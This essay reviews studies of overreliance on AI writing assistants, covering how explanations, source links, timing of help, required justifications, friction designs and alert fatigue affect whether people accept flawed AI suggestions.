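| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Showing sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a warning is supposed to do. People also spent longer on the questions when they had sources, especially when the AI's answer was wrong, and 45 of them wrote that they had overruled the AI when the links contradicted it. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but some participants said that the mere presence of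 links made an answer more credible, which would be dangerous with a system that invents references.

Explanations were less harmful when they contradicted themselves. The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave the country's population as 213 million, out of 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent explanations.

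### A gauge for borrowed text

Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need to be confronted during the task, alongside the suggestions. The editor Welzel and Vincent present in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* does something like this. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the draft show how similar the two are. The bars move as they type, but they can still accept, edit or ignore the AI's text. Welzel and Vincent built the editor because people in their main experiment often said they had taken only ideas or direction from the AI, while their texts had also moved towards its wording and tone.

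Four university students tried the editor. Each wrote three paragraphs on a topic they chose, thinking aloud and using any AI system they liked. They were then interviewed. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some text and found this helpful, "because like I definitely did that". Another tried to push the bars "down, down" and said the tool had kept them mindful of their AI use.

A third student drew the opposite conclusion: "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." Welzel and Vincent consider this a legitimate use of the tool, since the bars are meant to help writers decide how much to use AI, and some may decide to use it more. That is reasonable if the student had been rejecting good help. But the bars can't show whether the help was good, so a low bar doesn't mean that borrowing more would improve the essay.

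The remaining student felt reassured because the structure bar was lower than expected. That reassurance may have been mistaken, because in the main experiment structure scores were very low even when people saw an AI suggestion, while meaning scores were high even when they saw none. Interpreting a bar therefore requires a baseline from unaided essays on the same topic, which isn't available when writers choose their own topics.

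These sessions suggest that the editor might work by making copying noticeable as it happens, but they are not evidence that it reduces misuse. The study had no comparison group without the bars, and nobody assessed whether the bars made the students' paragraphs better or truer to their views. The students had also just heard how the editor worked and were talking aloud, which would make most people think about their use of AI even without the bars. Welzel and Vincent call the study a "design provocation" and say that four people are too few for strong claims about its effect.

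In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, adding reflection to the use of ChatGPT halved a measure of self-serving explanations, from 0.42 to 0.21. Students became more even-handed in assigning credit for right answers and blame for wrong ones. This could make them more careful next time, but students can explain their mistakes more fairly without making fewer of them.

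### Lowering the score and keeping the idea

A student who wants to lower the bars can write more independently or reword what the AI wrote. Suppose an assistant suggests "Closing the centre to cars would cost small shopkeepers their customers", and the writer changes this to "Corner shops would lose trade if drivers couldn't get in". The sentences share one of their twenty distinct words, so their vocabulary score is 0.05, even though the writer took the whole point from the AI. The bar for meaning might stay high, but it would also be fairly high for someone who had thought of the shopkeepers unaided.

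Writers who reword a sentence may discover that they don't believe it, but rewording can also hide where the sentence came from. One of the four students already ran finished papers through AI detectors, and liked the bars because they would save time at the end. This student seems to have been thinking more about passing the detectors than about the argument.

Welzel and Vincent anticipate this. They say the aim is to make borrowing visible so that writers can choose, and that such tools should not enforce rules or treat low similarity as good writing. By that standard, a score that stays high doesn't in itself mean the editor has failed. But it is still unclear how people will behave once they have a score, particularly students whose teachers may be looking at a similar one. And if the borrowed idea remains after the score falls, the tool has failed by its own standard, because the AI's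 influence has become harder to see.

### Marking the AI's words

A text editor that supplies the suggestions can record which words the writer accepted, so it doesn't have to estimate similarity. It can then mark those words, perhaps in a different colour. This would prevent writers from forgetting which sentences were theirs, and might lead them to check the sentences that need it.

In *Human or machine?*, a study of people who correct translations, 93 per cent of the 60 participants agreed that they check a text more carefully when they believe it comes from AI. But only a third agreed that they feel more doubt when editing such texts. It would be more useful to know how many errors they catch, and how much sound wording they change because of the label.

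In their interviews, Bhat and colleagues used replays that highlighted the suggestions each writer had accepted, so the replays come close to showing what marking might do. The writer who noticed from the replay that their post had drifted from a neutral position still saw nothing to correct. Marking the suggestions during writing instead of afterwards might have prompted more changes.

Marks would also miss whatever the writer typed after reading a suggestion. The people in Williams-Ceci's first experiment who accepted none of the assistant's words would have seen no marks, even though their opinions had moved towards the views in its suggestions.

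## Changing when help arrives and what form it takes

Marking the words a writer accepts can't undo the influence of a suggestion they have already read. A designer could instead hold suggestions back until the writer has some ideas, or offer something less complete than a finished sentence. The 30-second wait and decide-first designs delayed help in a similar way, but in tasks with right answers.

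Suppose the person writing about closing a city centre to cars has already noted three points: air quality, bus times and a father who can't walk far. If the AI then suggests a sentence about shopkeepers' losses, the writer can compare it with those points before deciding whether to include it. Without the notes, a writer who agrees with the sentence will probably accept it, as most of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees did. Changing the form of the help leaves the writer more to decide. An outline that lists "effects on shops" leaves the writer to decide whether shops would gain or lose, and the question "Who would be worse off?" leaves the writer to work out who that is.

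### Ideas first, then the AI

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as the claim that urine can make a jellyfish sting more painful. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to save three ideas of their own before they could open it.

| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
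| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Confidence in own creativity (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The abstract reports that early use reduced the number of original ideas. However, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.063), and the count included ideas that came from the AI.

The other three differences were significant, but the difference in similarity comes partly from the study's design, because people in the second group wrote at least three ideas before seeing any of the AI's. The similarity score also combines, without averaging, an idea's similarity to every idea the AI offered, so it tends to rise as a person requests more AI ideas.

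Qin and colleagues did not rate the quality of the ideas, and they told participants not to worry about whether the ideas were factual. Their experiment is therefore evidence that starting without AI increases writers' sense of ownership and probably reduces how many AI suggestions they adopt, but it is not evidence that starting this way reduces misuse.

Many writers may start without AI even when it is available. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight people with unlimited access to AI began the essay themselves.

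AI also shapes how people tell a story when the idea is their own. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who brainstormed without AI and then used it to write short stories still produced more similar stories than people who had no AI. Editing made the wording more varied, but the structure and style stayed similar. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found that the balance between creativity and diversity depended on whether a person planned, wrote, reviewed or revised a story while AI did the rest.

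### Ten minutes or thirty

The best evidence on timing comes from Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people seven documents about a town with contaminated water. Acting as city councillors, participants wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluting company's offer, which would end the lawsuits against it. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could consult a chatbot about the documents only in the first third of that time, some only in the last third, some throughout, and some not at all.

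Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score (out of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
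| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

The effect of timing depended on how long people had to write. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late scored higher, but no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The evidence that delay hurts writers who are short of time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves essays when writers have more time.

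People with early access and people with late access spent the same amount of time working alone. But among people with early access, the 30-minute essays contained only 0.3 more arguments absent from the chatbot's replies than the 10-minute essays did, compared with 1.8 more among people with late access. We would expect this if people search less for their own ideas once they have seen the AI's.

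Late access also made essays less one-sided. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but balanced them better. Eight of the late-access writers had argued only against the offer, then added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. These additions would count as more borrowing on a similarity score, though they probably improved the essays.

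### When people revise their own text

In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), 97 graduate students wrote short hints to help someone fix faulty code without giving away the solution. One group worked alone, another could click to see a hint by GPT-4, and a third wrote their own hint first, then saw the AI's and revised theirs. The AI's hints varied in quality, and students knew the hints might be wrong.

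About 45 per cent of the hints by students working alone identified none of the mistakes in the code, compared with 25 per cent when students could request the AI's hint and 12.5 per cent when they wrote their own hint before seeing the AI's. Writing first produced significantly better hints than working alone, but not significantly better ones than having the AI's hint on request. The benefit may therefore have come more from the AI's help than from writing first.

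Students who wrote their own hint first also couldn't always tell whether it was better than the AI's. About 39 per cent of them made revisions that harmed their hint, sometimes alongside improvements. One had asked whether the programmer was using the right column of data, then revised the hint to name the correct column, which gave away the answer. Another deleted a correct fix, perhaps because the AI's hint didn't mention it. Students in both AI groups also struggled to find mistakes the AI had missed, including a simple one about rounding.

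### Sentences, whole drafts and outlines

Two older experiments with GPT-3 varied the length of suggestions while keeping the task the same, and both found better writing with the longer ones. Short suggestions should have worked better if leaving writers more to decide makes them think more.

In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), 120 people replied to letters from the public to politicians. They wrote without AI, requested individual sentences from it, or had it generate a whole reply to edit.

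| | No AI | Sentences | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for three replies | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Share of text from the AI | 0% | 51% | 76% |
| Readers' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People accepted 26 per cent of the whole replies without editing them, and felt they had contributed less to the writing. But if the purpose was a helpful answer, withholding whole replies would have caused disuse. Readers rated the AI's unedited replies at only 0.62, so people's edits seem to have been worthwhile.

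In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 131 people each wrote three argumentative essays, one without AI, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. Compared with no AI, sentence suggestions lowered essay quality by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, while paragraph suggestions raised it by 0.18. Writers' feelings of ownership fell by 3.7 points out of 20 with sentence suggestions and by 5.7 with paragraph suggestions.

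The order of the tasks makes the gain from paragraph suggestions uncertain. Ninety-four of the 131 people wrote their unaided essay right after the one with paragraph suggestions, and the researchers noticed that quality dropped between the two. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from people writing worse after losing the suggestions.

The researchers suspect that sentence suggestions do harm because writers keep switching between composing and judging. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees made a similar complaint. Shorter suggestions leave more of the text to the writer, but they can also interrupt the thinking needed to write it.

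Outlines might avoid this, but hardly anyone has tested them fairly. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, the outline and the complete answer came with different tasks. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated help with ideas from help with sentences, but only two of its 13 students received help with ideas alone.

Presenting suggestions as coaching doesn't seem to be enough. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study with 176 participants, writers who could ask a coach called Emma for help still felt less ownership than they did without AI. Emma's advice appeared as grey text that writers could accept with the Tab key, so only the presentation had changed.

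### Questions and feedback

A chatbot that only asks questions gives the writer no text to accept. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) built one that asks students about weaknesses in their arguments, then helps them plan a revision without supplying any wording. In a study of 65 secondary-school students, they compared it with an ordinary chatbot that used the same interface and language model.

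Students who used the questioning chatbot discussed ideas more (56 per cent, compared with 44 per cent). About 40 per cent of all students improved their essay scores. Students who moved from discussing an idea to revising the essay tended to improve more, but this may be because keener students did more of both. Favero and colleagues treat the comparisons as exploratory.

Questions can still influence what people write about. A student asked "Who would be worse off?" may write about shopkeepers instead of air quality without considering which subject was better.

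People can also ignore questions and feedback. Favero and colleagues cite records from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom revised nothing after receiving AI feedback. When people do revise, the gains may be small. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), writers' drafts improved by an average of 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale after AI feedback. Whether the AI was objective or flattering made no detectable difference to final quality.

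### Making short prompts hard work

A designer can also require more effort from people before the AI writes anything. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts tedious to submit. People writing prompts for an AI-generated story had to fill a gauge before sending them. Typing 150 words filled it. People who typed fewer had to fill the rest by holding down a button for up to a minute or moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times (203 times for a 15-word prompt).

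Twenty-nine people tried both techniques after first using an ordinary button.

| Median | Ordinary button | Press and hold | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Feeling of ownership (0 to 100) | 28 | 41 | 48 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Both techniques significantly increased prompt length and ownership. But because everyone used the ordinary button first, some of the increase may have come from practice. With each technique, 16 of the 29 people submitted a prompt that was the same length as when they first tried the button or slider. Most of them put up with the tedium instead of writing more.

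In a second experiment, 30 other people also saw questions about their story, such as how two characters became friends, while they paused. Median prompt length rose to about 150 words with both techniques, compared with 19 with the ordinary button. But they did not feel significantly more ownership than people who had used the same techniques without questions. In both experiments, ownership was more closely related to mental demand than to prompt length.

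Joshi and Vogel did not test whether people judged the stories any better. Participants read the story and clicked to continue, so they never had to catch a flawed suggestion or decide what to keep. One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story because "I sort of had to work for it". Moving a slider adds nothing to a plot, so people can evidently feel more ownership without thinking harder about the text.

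A longer prompt could still help with judgement in another way, because someone who has written down what they want from a story can check the result against it. The stories did resemble the longer prompts more closely.

### Who loses when help is held back

Holding back help will cause some disuse, which may do the most harm to people who find writing difficult. In the essay experiment, paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.53 points for people who didn't write regularly, but by only 0.07 for regular writers. Professional writers showed no significant gain, though the experiment included only about seven.

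Early help doesn't necessarily make people more confident, however. Qin's participants who had AI from the start became less confident in their creativity, and one said the AI's speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". Those who began alone stayed about as confident as before. But Qin and colleagues did not look separately at people who lacked confidence to begin with, who might find three blank boxes discouraging.

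Delaying help might be worthwhile if it helped people learn more, but the evidence that it does is mixed. When given 30 minutes, Zhi's participants remembered significantly less of the documents if they had the chatbot throughout than if they never had it. On a test at the end of their course, Singh's students who had worked alone or written first averaged 5.7 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for those with AI on request, but the difference among these 55 students was not significant.

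There is even less evidence about people writing in a second language. English was the first language of 93 per cent of the people in the essay experiment, and Zhi and colleagues recruited only fluent speakers. Favero and colleagues describe a study by Wang in which second-language writers used an assistant that only asked questions. These writers improved more in using evidence and answering counterarguments than students who had ordinary feedback from peers and teachers, but the study didn't compare the assistant with one that supplied sentences.

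The nurse writing about elderly patients in his second language needs help with wording more than with ideas. Writing rough notes first would take him little effort if he could use his own language, but an assistant that then refused to give him fluent sentences would withhold the help he came for. A fluent writer with nothing to say might need a question first and no help with sentences. None of these experiments tested an assistant that adjusts to this difference between writers.

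## What friction costs

A writer who has to justify every suggestion spends time on the sound ones as well as the flawed ones, so catching each flaw takes more time when flaws are rare.

### Minutes per flaw avoided

In the written-justification experiment by Tao and colleagues, among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who gave reasons took a median of 296.6 seconds over eight suggestions, and those who gave none took 120.5. The difference is roughly 22 seconds per suggestion, or 37 minutes per 100. Giving reasons also lowered acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points.

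| Flawed suggestions per 100 | Fewer flawed ones accepted | Extra minutes for each one avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 153 |

The first row matches the experiment. The other rows assume that students would accept the same share of flawed suggestions however rare these became. The acceptance rates cover all students, but the times exclude those who accepted every suggestion. Including them, and weighting each group's median by the group's size, makes little difference, lowering the time per suggestion from 22 seconds to about 21.

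Even a small drop in writers' acceptance of sound suggestions, which the experiment couldn't rule out, could outweigh the benefit of avoiding flawed ones. If 95 of every 100 suggestions are sound, a drop of two percentage points means writers accept 1.9 fewer sound suggestions, more than the 1.2 flawed ones they avoid.

Whether 31 minutes is too long depends on how much harm a flaw would do. Asking writers for reasons makes sense for a grant application in which an invented theory could waste days, but not for an email in which the worst flaw is a clumsy sentence. In a writing course, the extra time may not be a drawback, since students are there partly to learn to judge suggestions.

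I found no good general figure for how often AI writing advice is flawed. In the sample that Tao's team checked, five of the suggestions meant to be sound (6.6 per cent) had unintended faults, and three of those only overstated a theoretical claim. The suggestions came from GPT-4.1, an older model, and concerned one kind of proposal. Invented references seem to be rarer in finished work. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the 53 NeurIPS papers with invented references were about 1 per cent of the 4,841 accepted that year. But that figure counts papers, and their writers had already had a chance to remove errors. The 5 per cent row is probably more realistic than the first row, at least for flaws that a reviewer can identify.

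Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how rare errors must be before checking stops being worthwhile. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, but 600 minutes are lost if it gets through. In Lijo's mathematical model, a person should then check drafts only if more than about 0.85 per cent of them contain an error. It is hard to know that a system's error rate is below this threshold. To be 95 per cent confident of it, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

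### Missing errors because they are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined this in visual search. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. The same effect occurs when people search for cancers in mammograms and weapons in luggage.

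*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. It separately estimated how well people can tell targets from other things and how much evidence they want before they report a target. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence (a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets apart did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

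If writers react in the same way, they will accept more suggestions of every kind as flaws become rarer. Asking for reasons would then take more time per flawed suggestion avoided only if this narrowed the gap between writers who give reasons and writers who don't. For example, if the gap halved to 12 percentage points and 5 per cent of suggestions were flawed, it would take about an hour to keep writers from accepting one flawed suggestion.

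Searching an X-ray is quite different from judging a paragraph, and writers seldom learn whether they judged a suggestion correctly. The shift was larger when people got feedback after every trial, presumably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people began instead to count borderline cases as targets once real ones became rare. A writer who did this would start finding fault with sound suggestions, leading to disuse.

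It is unclear whether slowing people down helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce these misses by several methods, including forcing slower responses. The only method that worked was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also caused more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other research in which delaying responses did reduce the shift.

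*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering, which would favour asking for written reasons over a simple delay. Writers can easily daydream through a 30-second wait, but it is harder to daydream while writing a sentence about a particular suggestion. It is still possible, as the students who gave "Not really necessary" as their reason four times may have shown.

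*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines another remedy, which is to plant extra targets. A writing assistant could likewise slip in an occasional bad suggestion and then reveal it. It would have to remove the suggestion from the text if the writer had accepted it, and writers might reasonably object to being given bad advice on purpose.

### Prompts that people stop reading

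A person who meets the same prompt every day may stop responding to it, which psychologists call *habituation*. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) measured this over three working weeks. Students were asked to download and rank three phone apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app could do. The students had to reject any app that could do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card, and they passed a quiz on these four things before they began.

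At the start, the students rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55 per cent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76 per cent. Rejections fell even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Some students may also have learned that ignoring a warning did no harm, since the researchers had made sure that the apps were safe.

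Habituation can spread from one kind of message to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues found that people who were used to a frequent, ordinary notification paid less attention to a new security warning, especially if the two looked alike. Writers could therefore pay less attention to a box asking why they accept a sentence, because it resembles other boxes that people close without reading.

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. The likelihood that they accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10 per cent for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same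 patient.

But when Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time, acceptance did not decline. Receiving too many reminders, or the same one again, seems to have mattered more than how long a reminder had been in use. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. All of these results come from observing ordinary practice, so clinicians who received more reminders may also have differed in other ways.

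Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts without reading them. One said that "you just click through them automatically". Many of these dismissals are probably correct. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug reactions in 2014, 5.5 million of them inappropriately, which would mean that about nine in ten dismissals were reasonable. The habit is dangerous because clinicians who dismiss alerts without reading them also dismiss the ones they should act on.

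Justifying a suggestion takes more than a click, so writers who got used to the question would probably answer it with stock phrases. Changing the question from time to time might help, as changing the look of the warnings did, but nobody has tested this over many writing sessions.

The few studies of repeated use with generative AI are inconclusive. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that asked them to reflect after talking to an AI system and again after a related email. The study can't show whether reflecting changed how much AI text they accepted, because it had so few participants and all of them had the extension.

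Better figures come from programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on Claude Code, a programming assistant that can ask for permission before it acts. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users may have stopped paying attention, or may have learned what the assistant does well. Part of the difference may also arise because people who disliked the assistant had presumably stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

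### Getting around the obstacle

Writers can switch to another AI system if they dislike the friction, but participants in an experiment have to use the interface they are given. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, thinks professionals may tolerate friction in medicine or law, but that in routine use people "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". He was giving an opinion rather than reporting a measurement. People in the meal experiment showed no clear aversion to the forcing designs, though they had tried them only briefly.

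In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) observed how people respond to obstacles built into a writing chatbot. Each of 24 people wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. They wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that each had a different obstacle. One chatbot answered only with questions, and another hid its reply after 15 seconds.

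All six obstacles increased workload and writing time. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the slowest design. People were also slower with all six designs than when they wrote without AI. They remembered their text best and felt the most ownership of it when they had written it alone. By those measures, they would have done better without the chatbot, but Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the paragraphs. The topics also required no research, so the AI could add little that people couldn't supply themselves.

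The clearest workarounds involved a chatbot that required prompts of at least 20 words and kept its replies to about half the length of the prompt. One person padded their prompts with strings of repeated letters, despite a check meant to prevent this. Another pasted the AI's earlier text back into new prompts. Both met the length requirement without adding any thought of their own. A third participant complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

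Some participants avoided an obstacle by taking on more of the work. When the chatbot kept hiding its reply, one participant gave up on it: "I just wrote it myself." This would be a success if the aim was to make people write more of their own text, but it would be disuse if the reply contained something useful. Others broke their requests into smaller parts, such as a thesis, a claim and then some evidence, and had to assemble the argument themselves.

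A writer required to give reasons can avoid the work even more easily by asking an AI system to write them. The log of reasons would then look more thoughtful than before, and a teacher would have no simple way to tell that an AI wrote it.

### Asking only when it is needed

If most of the burden comes from interrupting people over sound suggestions, the obvious remedy is to interrupt them only when something may be wrong. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes hospital systems that rank alerts by severity, require a justification only for overriding serious ones, or learn which alerts a particular doctor ignores and stop showing them. Only single-site studies have shown that these approaches are feasible. A system that stops showing ignored alerts also risks hiding the ones a careless doctor most needs to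 see.

In writing, it is easiest to try with references, because software can look them up. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested how well AI systems detect invented references. They consider it realistic that 2 per cent of references are invented, or 20 in every 1,000. The table applies the published detection rates to that case.

| Checker | Invented references flagged (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
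|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 1 in 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 1 in 10 |
| Two-stage checker | 20 | 36 | 1 in 3 |

The two-stage checker first uses the researchers' own software, then sends doubtful cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers treat the checker's score as an upper bound because they developed the software alongside the test.

Even the first checker would save a lot of time. At 22 seconds each, giving reasons for all 1,000 references would take about six hours, while giving them for the 59 flagged ones would take about 22 minutes. But half of the invented references would get no flag, and writers might take the absence of a flag as a sign that a reference is sound, which would be an error of omission. Frequent false alarms would also teach writers to ignore the flags. (For a flagged reference, it would be more useful to ask the writer to find the source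 than to justify citing it.)

An assistant could also let writers accept comma changes in bulk but ask them about changes in meaning, such as "may reduce costs" becoming "reduces costs". It would sometimes be wrong about which changes matter, but comparing two versions of a sentence is at least a well-defined task.

Knowing when to interrupt someone writing an opinion essay is much harder. The suggested sentence about shopkeepers' losses, for example, contains no error for software to find. Even for references, *HALLMARK* notes that conferences have not agreed on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as invented, and which checker performs best depends on the definition used. Careful writers could disagree far more about whether a sentence belongs in an essay.

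An assistant could use the writer's behavior rather than the text to decide when to ask for a reason, asking only after very quick acceptances, like those of the students who accepted all eight suggestions. But people also accept quickly when a suggestion is plainly right, and a writer who learned the rule could wait a few seconds to avoid the question. Communications of the ACM describes a system that first asks probe questions to gauge how much people rely on AI, then intervenes more with heavy users. To use such a system for opinion essays, someone would first have to decide how much reliance is too much.

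Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to control the friction. One, who had already settled on an argument and wanted supporting evidence, found the chatbot's questions frustrating but thought questions would be useful while looking for ideas. Letting writers switch friction on would avoid many pointless interruptions, but it would help least when writers don't realise they need friction, as with most of those Bhat and colleagues interviewed.

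Writers could instead note in advance the two or three points they most want to make, and ask the assistant to question any suggestion that changes or displaces one. The assistant would then have specific points to check suggestions against. This would not help writers who are still working out what they think.
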